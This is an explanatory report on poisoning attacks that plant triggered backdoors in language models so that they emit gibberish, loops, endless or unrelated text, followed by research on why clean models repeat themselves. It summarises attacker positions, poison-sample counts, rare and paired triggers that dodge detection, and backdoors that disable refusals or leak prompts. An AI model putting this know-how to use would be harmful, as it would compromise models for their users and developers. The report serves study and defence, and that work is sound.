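# Backdoors that make text completion models produce degenerate text

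## What is a backdoor in a text completion model?

A text completion model is a language model that continues whatever text it receives. A backdoor in such a model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a rare word, a name, a phrase or some other feature of the text. Some backdoors make the model write degenerate text. After the trigger, a model that otherwise writes normally produces gibberish, repeats itself, runs on without stopping or switches to an unrelated subject. Security researchers call the gibberish variety a denial-of-service attack because the user gets no usable answer. Attackers mostly plant these backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering or adding some of the model's training examples.

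### How a language model writes

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the preceding tokens, called the context, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's example, which uses a vocabulary of only four words, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate rule picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model then computes new probabilities. Because the model's output becomes part of its input, one bad token can affect all the later ones.

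The vocabulary includes a special end-of-text token. Like any other token, it has a probability at every step, and generation ends when the decoding rule picks it. The software around the model usually sets a length limit as well. For example, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate text until it produced this token or reached 200 tokens. If the end-of-text token's probability stays negligible, the output runs to the limit.

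The rule for picking the next token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same context always yields the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners avoid it with large models because the text is generic and often quite repetitive. Random sampling instead draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. But a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that sampling occasionally picks one.

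Two common adjustments deal with this. The first is temperature, a number τ that divides every score u before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities. The other adjustment is nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and samples from the set. With p = 0.5 the set in the example is "all" and "the", because the probability of "all" alone is below 0.5, and their rescaled probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43.

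Experimenters studying backdoors have used different sampling settings: temperature 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.5, and sampling from the ten most probable tokens. The same poisoned model could score differently under each.

### Training and perplexity

A model gets its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It may change all of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) or only some. One method, prefix-tuning, leaves the weights fixed and trains a short prefix instead. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into training on instructions with good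 responses, training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

During pretraining, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Perplexity, the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is the exponential of that average. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ:

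perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) )

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing the last token with a random one to which the model gives a probability of 1/80,000 raises the perplexity tenfold, to 40. Because one out-of-place token can have such a large effect, perplexity is a natural way to detect gibberish. It also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models with different vocabularies are unreliable.

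Poisoning works because the training loss measures how well the model predicts the training text, regardless of whether that text is good. If random characters repeatedly follow a certain phrase in a set of training documents, the model lowers its loss on those documents by learning to predict random characters after that phrase.

### What the attacker needs

Each example that an attacker alters or adds is a poisoned sample. It typically pairs the trigger with the target output, the text or kind of text that the attacker wants the model to produce. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker wants the planted behaviour to appear reliably when the trigger is present, and the model's behaviour and abilities to stay unchanged when it is absent. The second aim distinguishes a backdoor from plain damage.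 Testers would quickly notice a model that always wrote gibberish, but they can miss a backdoor because ordinary evaluations are unlikely to contain the trigger.

If a backdoor's trigger is a common word, the backdoor will activate in ordinary use and users will notice it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) therefore uses rare letter strings such as "cf". These strings also hardly ever appear in a user's fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning does little to overwrite what the model has learned about them.

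### Three attacker positions

An attacker's control depends on which stage of the model's development they can reach. Someone who publishes text on the web for a developer to collect for pretraining has the least control. Souly and colleagues consider this kind of tampering feasible, based on 2023 work by Carlini and others. The web attacker has no control over the training run, and the backdoor may not survive the developer's later training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the enormous size of pretraining sets offers less protection than it seemed to.

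An attacker who contributes fine-tuning data works with a much smaller dataset. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, point out that OpenAI trained on prompts from customers, and that one academic collection of tasks encouraged anyone to contribute. Their attacker adds about 50 to 500 examples and has no access to the model's weights. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who sell fine-tuning data to developers, though Souly and colleagues concede that the practicality of this is less well studied.

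An attacker who releases a finished model has the most control. Kurita and colleagues imagine one who offers a copy of a well-known model for download, or a model supposedly specialised for some field. This attacker can change the training procedure or the weights directly, as well as the data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, and complain that the literature often uses "poisoning" for both. The main obstacle for the attacker is that users may fine-tune the model and weaken the backdoor without knowing it exists.

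Backdoor attacks can also steer a model's internal activations or plant malicious steps in its written reasoning. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists both methods but describes data poisoning as the most practical, since the attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the training data.

### Why generation differs from classification

Much of the field's terminology comes from work on classifiers. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and concluded that this terminology does not fully fit models that generate text. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels and the attacker wants one in particular, so success is easy to measure. Kurita and colleagues used the Label Flip Rate, the share of inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is present. In their tests on film reviews, with one trigger word per sentence, the rate was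 at or near 100% in most settings, compared with 4.2% for a clean model.

Completions in open-ended generation have no correct label, since many continuations of the same text are acceptable. Two samples from a clean model will also differ from each other, so a change in the output after the trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. The experimenter has to choose a property that the triggered output should have and find a way to detect it. Fendley and colleagues give a general definition in which a success function F scores each output y between 0 and 1, and the attack success rate is the average score over N inputs with the trigger.

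attack success rate = (1/N) Σ F(y_i)

For a classifier, F is 1 when the label is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. For generated text, F may be a person's judgement or another model's score, and errors in F cause errors in the success rate. The same review replaces accuracy on clean inputs with a broader "clean performance", which could be measured by perplexity, among other options. It defines the poisoning rate as the fraction of training samples that are poisoned.

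In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a model write negative text whenever the input contained "Apple iPhone", a phrase that ordinary users type unprompted. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus 5 to 150 poisoned samples, generated 100 continuations of the phrase and judged their sentiment by hand. When the poisoned samples contained the phrase, it took about 50 of them before the model began to write negative sentences. In the same paper, 50 such samples were enough to make a sentiment classifier fail on every test sentence. The effect on the language model was modest with 150 concealed samples, which never mention the phrase. Nearly 20% of the continuations were negative, and with only 100 continuations, that figure could be off by some eight percentage points either way.

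In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an attack by someone who releases a finished model. They retrained GPT-2 at a poisoning rate of 2.5% so that it would produce offensive text after a sentence containing the trigger words. They then fine-tuned the result on 100,000 clean passages, as a user might, adjusting either part of the system or all of it. They measured success by the toxic rate, the share of responses in which an automatic detector flagged at least one sentence. Across 800 prompts with the trigger, the toxic rate was 94% to 97% after partial fine-tuning and 74% to 80% after full fine-tuning. Across 800 prompts without the trigger, it stayed below 5%. Perplexity on clean text, 9.75 for the original model, rose by less than 0.2.

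Because these results depend on the detector, Zhang and colleagues had people rate 40 of the responses. The raters found toxicity in 93% of the responses that the detector had flagged and in 2% of the rest, so the detector seems sound, though the sample was small. The attack still worked when the attacker could only poison the fine-tuning data, although the toxic rate fell to between 82% and 89% with partial fine-tuning and to between 60% and 73% with full fine-tuning.

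In one study, some triggers required two words together. At first, one of the two words alone produced toxic text in up to 66% of prompts, but training the model not to respond to either word alone reduced the rate to below 9%. A defender who tests suspicious words one at a time could easily miss such a backdoor.

In their gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues compare outputs with and without the trigger, and count the attack as successful if the trigger greatly raises perplexity. Zhang and colleagues instead took stable perplexity as a sign that the model still wrote well without the trigger, and they meant the offensive completions to be fluent too.

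The idea of a backdoor in a neural network came from image recognition. In 2017 Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in a training set so that an image classifier would misread signs with those stickers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the spread of backdoors to text classifiers, where the triggers were first inserted words and phrases and later a sentence's style or syntax. Backdoors for offensive completions and for negative completions followed in 2020. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), a paper on code-suggestion models, describes one attack as changing the model's parameters directly and the other as changing only the training data, although Zhang and colleagues had tried both methods. Degenerate output was already among the results of Wan and colleagues in 2023. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, their models often answered with a single letter when a text mentioned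 the trigger phrase, even on kinds of task that the attacker had not poisoned. From 2024 researchers made degenerate text the goal, first with triggers for gibberish, in work by a different Zhang and co-authors, and then with triggers for output that does not end.

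## What counts as degenerate text?

The usual definition of degeneration comes from research on models that nobody had poisoned. Holtzman and colleagues applied the word to output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. In one example, they gave GPT-2 a news item about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes to continue. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable one overall, the model soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. With random sampling, it wrote an incoherent passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

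Other researchers use the word more narrowly or apply it to something else. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, use it only for "repetitive and dull loops". *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that turn images of documents into text, uses it for repetitive or generic sequences. Neither definition covers random characters, which several backdoor attacks are designed to produce. Wan and colleagues describe their poisoned models' single-letter answers as "degenerate outputs", although these are not loops. A claim that a backdoor causes degeneration is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the output.

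### Open-ended generation

Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended generation, in which a model has to continue a passage coherently. They contrasted it with directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation or summarization. A French sentence has many acceptable English translations, but they all have to convey its meaning. A continuation of "The ferry to the island leaves at nine, and" doesn't have to convey a particular meaning, so it could be about tickets, the weather or a passenger who has overslept. Some tasks, such as a conversation with a booking system, fall in between.

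A text completion model can continue a prompt in many ways, but the continuation still has to fit what came before. Most disagreements about degenerate text are about how closely it has to fit, which is a matter of judgement.

Souly and colleagues tested backdoors on an open-ended task, giving their models the beginnings of documents to continue, whereas many of the tasks in Wan and colleagues' tests were directed, such as translation and summarization. Loops are easier to recognise in a directed task because the input shows roughly what the output should contain. According to Holtzman and colleagues, loops are also less of a problem in directed tasks, for much the same reason.

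### Comparison with human text

Holtzman and colleagues could not mark any single continuation as right or wrong, so they compared large collections of generated text with human writing. They gave the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 openings of at most 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method. Their measures included perplexity, calculated with GPT-2 itself, and the share of passages that got stuck in a loop, which they defined as a phrase of at least two tokens repeating three or more times at the end of the passage.

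| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is far too predictable compared with human writing, while random sampling produces text that is too surprising. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that a good decoding method should match the perplexity of human writing rather than minimise perplexity. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which would explain why models don't assign the highest probability to human text. Degenerate text from a backdoor therefore doesn't all lie at one end of the perplexity scale, since gibberish usually raises perplexity and a loop usually lowers it.

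Averages like these are a poor guide to any single passage. Nucleus sampling came close to the human figures, yet in one example about stranded whales the model seemed to confuse whales with birds and began writing about birds. The loop rate for beam search also makes its output look better than it is. Passages became shorter as the number of candidates grew, and with 64 or more candidates GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt, leaving an empty passage that contains no loops but is no better as a continuation.

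### Five outcomes in backdoor studies

Backdoor studies report at least five outcomes after a trigger. The examples below are invented and all continue the ferry prompt. A normal continuation might be "passengers should buy their tickets the day before."

| Outcome | Invented continuation |
|---|---|
| Gibberish | "qv7 lumen]] ørt 03 basket;; ~hni per" |
| Repetition loop | "the ferry leaves at nine, and the ferry leaves at nine, and the ferry leaves at nine" |
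| Non-termination | "the crossing takes an hour. The harbour has a café. The café sells soup. The soup is hot. …", and so on up to the length limit |
| Very short or empty output | "e", or nothing at all |
| Fluent but unrelated text | "Basalt forms when lava cools quickly near the surface." |

Holtzman and colleagues' definition of degenerate text includes bland text, but this list does not. Producing bland text would be a poor goal for an attacker who wants to deny users an answer, because bland text can still answer their questions.

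"Gibberish" has a weaker and a stronger sense. Holtzman and colleagues use it in the weaker sense for the unicorn passage, which consists mostly of English words in roughly English sentences. Souly and colleagues planted gibberish in the stronger sense, using sequences of random tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted random Unicode characters and counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100 under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-instruct. At that level the model gives the typical token a probability below 1%. Text sampled randomly from GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 22.73, so most text like the unicorn passage would probably fall well below the threshold, even allowing for the difference between models. From here on, "gibberish" has only the stronger sense.

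In their more effective attack, Wan and colleagues trained a model to answer with the trigger phrase itself. This had the unintended effect of making its answers very short, and sometimes the model returned only the end-of-text token. On inputs with the trigger, its outputs averaged 2.0 characters, compared with 27.3 for an unpoisoned model and 28.3 for the reference answers. The standard deviation was 12.7 characters, so a few outputs must have been much longer.

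Degenerate text can also result from a failed attack. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with harmful requests. In the sample they print, the model neither refused nor complied. It produced nonsense that kept returning to the phrase "More Brash and Claiming". A tester who found such output would be right to suspect a backdoor but would probably misjudge its purpose.

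Repetition and non-termination often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A model can repeat a sentence four times and then produce the end-of-text token, or it can produce varied text without stopping. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models to run on in several patterns, including repeating one word, extending a string by a fixed rule, and counting upwards from zero. A model that counts to the length limit never writes the same number twice, so a test for repeated phrases alone could miss it.

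A single output can also combine several outcomes. *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) includes GPT-2's completion of an email about an employment contract that contains a trigger. The model writes two fluent sentences about a medical condition, which were the planted text. It then starts repeating the second sentence and breaks off partway through a repetition, presumably at the length limit. The loop was not part of the target output, and GPT-2 often loops without any attack, so the attacker may have planted only the change of subject.

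### Hard cases

Song lyrics that end with the same line three times count as a loop under Holtzman and colleagues' rule, as did about one in 360 of their human passages. Whether such repetition is degenerate depends on the prompt, since three identical lines are a reasonable continuation of a song but not of a sentence about a ferry timetable.

When a user asks for repetition, repeated text is the correct answer, so repetition alone does not show that text is degenerate. A model told to write "hello" fifty times should do so. Gao and colleagues poisoned OpenAI models with a request of this kind, and the models repeated whatever word the user named but ignored the number, continuing to the limit of 16,384 tokens. The fault was non-termination, since the user had asked for the repetition itself.

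Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They describe gibberish as a "collapse" of the model's output distribution and the switch to German as a "targeted shift". A language switch alone is not degeneration, because the German text can be fluent and can stay on the prompt's subject, even if some readers cannot use it. German text that left the subject would count as unrelated text, just as it would in English. The experiment's success rate recorded only whether the language changed, so it does not show how often the German text stayed on the subject.

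A refusal is short and does not do what the user asked, but it is an intelligible response and often the right one. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, so the backdoor switched refusal off. An attacker could do the reverse and make a model refuse harmless requests after a trigger. The user would get no help, as with gibberish, but the text would still be intelligible, so denial of service is a broader category than degenerate text.

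A short completion is not necessarily degenerate either. Jiang and colleagues also gave the same poisoned GPT-2 the email without the trigger. The email text broke off at "What happens to the Rest", and the model correctly added "ricted Stock" and stopped. A test that flagged every completion under twenty characters would have counted this as a failure.

A fluent answer can be too long, which wastes the reader's time and the operator's money, but it is only long-winded if it keeps to its subject and ends by itself. Non-termination means that the model reaches the token limit without producing the end-of-text token. Many ordinary articles are longer than the 200-token limit that Holtzman and colleagues used, so reaching a low limit is evidence of a backdoor only if a clean model with the same prompts and settings reaches it much less often.

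Copying the prompt fits none of the five outcomes well. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a trigger that makes a model repeat its prompt word for word, which an attacker could use to extract private instructions. The output is readable and related to the prompt, and one copy is not a loop, but a user who asked a question still gets no answer. It makes more sense to treat this as a leak than as degeneration, because the copied text is useful to the attacker only if it is intact.

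### Is fluent but unrelated text degenerate?

The medical passage in the contract email is the hardest output to classify. It is the target output in both the 2024 paper and the earlier *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023), which both have "degenerate" in their titles. It describes tumor lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer treatment, and lists its effects on the body. The researchers chose it because its rare medical terms do not occur in their datasets, which makes a successful attack easy to detect. The 2024 paper also lists other possible targets, such as replacing every number in a correct answer with zero or inserting insults into it. Those outputs would be false or offensive but, unlike the medical passage, would still address the input.

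The medical passage is arguably not degenerate. Both sentences are grammatical and informative, and the second follows from the first. The passage is neither bland nor repetitive, and it makes sense when read alone. In Souly and colleagues' terms, it looks more like a targeted shift than a collapse. In one of the 2024 examples, it was also better English than the output without the trigger. The poisoned summarization model wrote that "the US comedy club is a new golden age" without the trigger and produced the medical passage with it.

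The opposing argument is that a text completion model's task is to continue a particular text. In the contract email, the model turns to medicine before finishing the word "Restricted". Holtzman and colleagues seem to judge coherence by this standard. They describe GPT-2's randomly sampled text as "incoherent and almost unrelated to the context" and fault another decoding method for veering off into an unrelated event. On this view, a passage that is coherent in itself can still be an incoherent continuation. An irrelevant paragraph on kidney failure helps the user no more than random characters would.

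The break from the prompt is sometimes less abrupt. In an illustration from the 2024 paper, the model correctly completes the unfinished sentence of an email before adding the medical text. Jiang and colleagues regard this as natural for text completion and count it as a successful attack. The description "unrelated" therefore applies to such an output only from the second sentence onwards.

The titles may also use "degenerate" in a different sense. They apply the word to the models rather than the text, and neither paper explains why. In statistics, a degenerate distribution puts all its probability on a single value. A model that gives the same passage after every triggered input comes close to that, while a model that writes random characters does the opposite, spreading its probability over many tokens. If the authors meant the statistical sense, their titles are accurate but have little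 to do with Holtzman and colleagues' definition.

The argument from the task is stronger for completion models, because a good continuation has to fit its context. But the medical passage is still a different kind of failure from gibberish. A reader can recognise gibberish or a long loop without seeing the prompt, but needs the prompt to tell that a sound paragraph about medicine is out of place. A detector that examines only the output has the same problem.

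In this report, "degenerate text" therefore covers all five outcomes, but only when the prompt does not call for such output. Fluent text on the wrong subject is called "unrelated text" so that results about it are not mistaken for evidence about gibberish or loops. "Degenerate text" excludes language switches that stay on the subject, refusals, copied prompts, and long answers that end on their own. The term applies whatever the cause of the output, so a loop from an unpoisoned GPT-2 is as degenerate as one from a poisoned model.

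## Why do language models repeat themselves without an attack?

An unpoisoned GPT-2 ended 74% of its greedy continuations in a loop, so a loop after a trigger is not in itself a sign of poisoning. Researchers have attributed loops to the decoding rule, the training loss, the words of the language, repetition in the training data, and a feedback effect in which each repeat makes the next one more probable. These explanations overlap. The feedback effect has the most direct evidence, but it is better at explaining why loops persist than why they start.

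### Decoding for the most probable text

Greedy decoding and beam search favour probable text, and loops are very probable. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a more thorough search would not find better text, because beam search output is already more probable per token than human writing and searching further would widen the gap.

Loops become gradually more common as decoding gets closer to greedy. When GPT-2 sampled from its 40 most probable tokens, 0.78% of passages ended in a loop. Keeping that limit and lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the share to 8.86%.

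Decoding explains how a model ends up in a loop, but not why the model gives loops such a high probability. People rarely write loops. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous sentence.

### The training loss

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute repetition to two flaws in the standard training loss. They argue that it optimizes the whole next-token distribution, although greedy decoding uses only the top token, and that it trains the model on human text, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

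They trained a language model on Wikitext-103 and had it continue passages greedily for 100 words. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They then added an "unlikelihood" term to the loss. For every unwanted token c, the term is

−log(1 − p(c))

which grows as the model gives c more probability. The unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the context and, in a later round of training, words that completed a repeated phrase in the model's own output. With both, the share of repeated sequences fell to 5.8%, while perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Using only the later round reduced repetition to 13.7% and left perplexity a little lower than before. Two models can therefore predict human text equally well and differ greatly in how much they repeat, which is good evidence that the standard loss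 does little to prevent loops.

It is weaker evidence that the loss causes them. A term that punishes repetition directly should reduce repetition whatever the cause.

### Common words and repetitive data

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* that the problem lies in language itself. They start with a simplified model that chooses each word based only on the previous word. Under greedy decoding, every word then has exactly one successor. Since the vocabulary is finite, the text must either reach the end-of-text token or return to a word it has already used, after which it repeats the same cycle forever.

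Sampling can break a repetition loop, but some words make the text likely to return to it. Fu and colleagues define a word's inflow as the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to it. They argue that high-inflow words cause loops, and that merging such a word with one that often precedes it into a single vocabulary item reduces repetition.

Real language models use far more context than one previous word. Fu and colleagues extend their result to such models by assuming that the extra context shifts the probabilities by small random amounts that average to zero. The feedback effect described below breaks this assumption because it consistently shifts the probabilities in one direction.

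The evidence for the role of inflow has also weakened. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 models pairs of random tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for the comparison, the token where most runs ended was among the top tenth by inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, that token stood out for its inflow in only one of the 13 models.

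Li and colleagues attribute repetition to the training data instead. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its texts were, cut it into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. To test for causation, they trained on full datasets while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. This substantially reduced repetition in the output. They argue that the remedies based on inflow and on the training loss work for the same reason, since each penalises repetition in the data.

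Their explanation also applies to some larger models. In greedy output from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 48% of two-word sequences were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition, cut this to 15%, while instructions built from Wikipedia text raised it to 54%. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less convincing than the hiding experiment.

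Training data cannot fully explain the repetition, however. Vera Zúñiga compared two models of similar size, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, both trained on a public collection called The Pile. Pythia ended up repeating a single token forever in 43% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo. Something other than the corpus or model size caused the difference, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim to know what. The result may not apply to ordinary text, because the effect mostly disappears when a model has 16 tokens of context instead of two.

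### Self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence affects the probability of its tokens. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

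The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. This helps explain why greedy decoding, which produces such sentences, is so prone to loops. But the effect also appeared with sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the repeated text does not have to make sense.

A simple calculation shows how much a rising probability matters. Suppose a loop has started, and after each cycle the model goes on to another with probability p. The expected number of cycles, counting the first, is

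1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the loop lasts 2 cycles on average, and at p = 0.99 it lasts 100. A small change in each token's probability can make this difference. If the repeated phrase has ten tokens, p is the product of their ten probabilities, so raising each one from 0.933 to 0.999 raises p from 0.5 to 0.99.

Actual loops can last even longer, since p rises as the loop goes on. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that if p approaches 1 fast enough, a loop has some chance of never ending, even under plain random sampling. They also tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. Half of the sentences reached a probability of at least 0.9 at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

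That figure matters because nucleus sampling, which helps keep models out of loops, can also trap them in one. With the sampling threshold set to 0.9, a token whose probability is 0.9 or more is the only one the sampler can choose, so the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang call this a lock. At this threshold, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts were still locked at the end of the test, compared with none under plain sampling.

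People rarely repeat whole sentences, but Xu and colleagues suggest that models learn to reinforce repetition because copying from the context is an easy shortcut. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) add in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that very little looping text may be needed in the training data. They trained small models on routes through a graph. When one training example in 1,000 was a pure loop, the probability of continuing a loop climbed towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

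### Neurons and features

The copying seems to involve induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it. These heads are also useful. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing them eliminated most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

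*Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the activations of individual neurons before and after the start of a loop in three English models and one Japanese model, and found neurons that became more active as the loop continued. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), such neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, while those in the top layers make the model copy it.

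*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used interventions to test whether features inside Qwen models cause repetition, which correlation alone would not show. The researchers decomposed the models' activity into separate features and picked out those that became much more active during endless repetition. Amplifying these features made normal output more repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in output prone to it. The researchers had expected harmless repetition to use different features, but it used the same ones, for instance when a user asked the model to repeat a question. A detector that watches only these features would therefore raise false alarms.

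Editing neurons also has limits as a remedy. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), edits reduced word-for-word loops, but the edited models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often corrected their answers endlessly when they lacked a fact. One generated thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, which the edit could not supply.

### Loops in reasoning models

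Reasoning models often loop in the long working they write out before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several open models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature all the reasoning models looped, and smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family.

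OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

Their graph experiment shows how such errors can produce a loop. At a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal, the training examples take the correct branch with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot distinguish the branches gives each one a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. The trained models reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random.

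*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, LoopBench, made of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logic puzzles. Loops of digits occurred in every kind of model, while loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Before a statement loop, the model often restated the same idea in different words and started many sentences with "But" or "Wait".

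| Model | Test | Share of outputs with a loop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME, low temperature | 76% | Pipis and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME, low temperature | 37% | Pipis and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | AIME, low temperature | 4% | Pipis and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | LoopBench | 30% | Duan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LoopBench | 62% | Duan and colleagues |
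| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | LoopBench, default settings | 5.3% | Duan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | LoopBench, default settings | 4.7% | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Lists, tables and similar, recommended settings | 21% | Chen and Wang |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lists, tables and similar, recommended settings | 16% | Chen and Wang |

The three studies define a loop differently, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Even so, the type of task clearly matters. Two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not loop on the AIME problems that Duan and colleagues used for comparison. On prompts for ordinary prose, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7% of Llama's.

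Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan's figures, the looping rate on LoopBench falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion in the distilled Qwen family, while it stays close to 30% at every size in the Qwen3 family. Larger size probably reduces looping in some families, but training seems to matter more.

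### The baseline for a backdoor test

A backdoor test has to subtract the rate at which a clean model loops, and that rate can vary, even for the same model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs from barely prompted models. The share of degenerate outputs was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

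The software used to run a model can also change how often it repeats itself. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B looped in 13% of conversations when run with code for inspecting its activations, but in under 1% when the same weights were run with the researchers' usual code. If an experimenter tested a poisoned model with one program and a clean model with the other, the difference could look like the effect of a weak backdoor.

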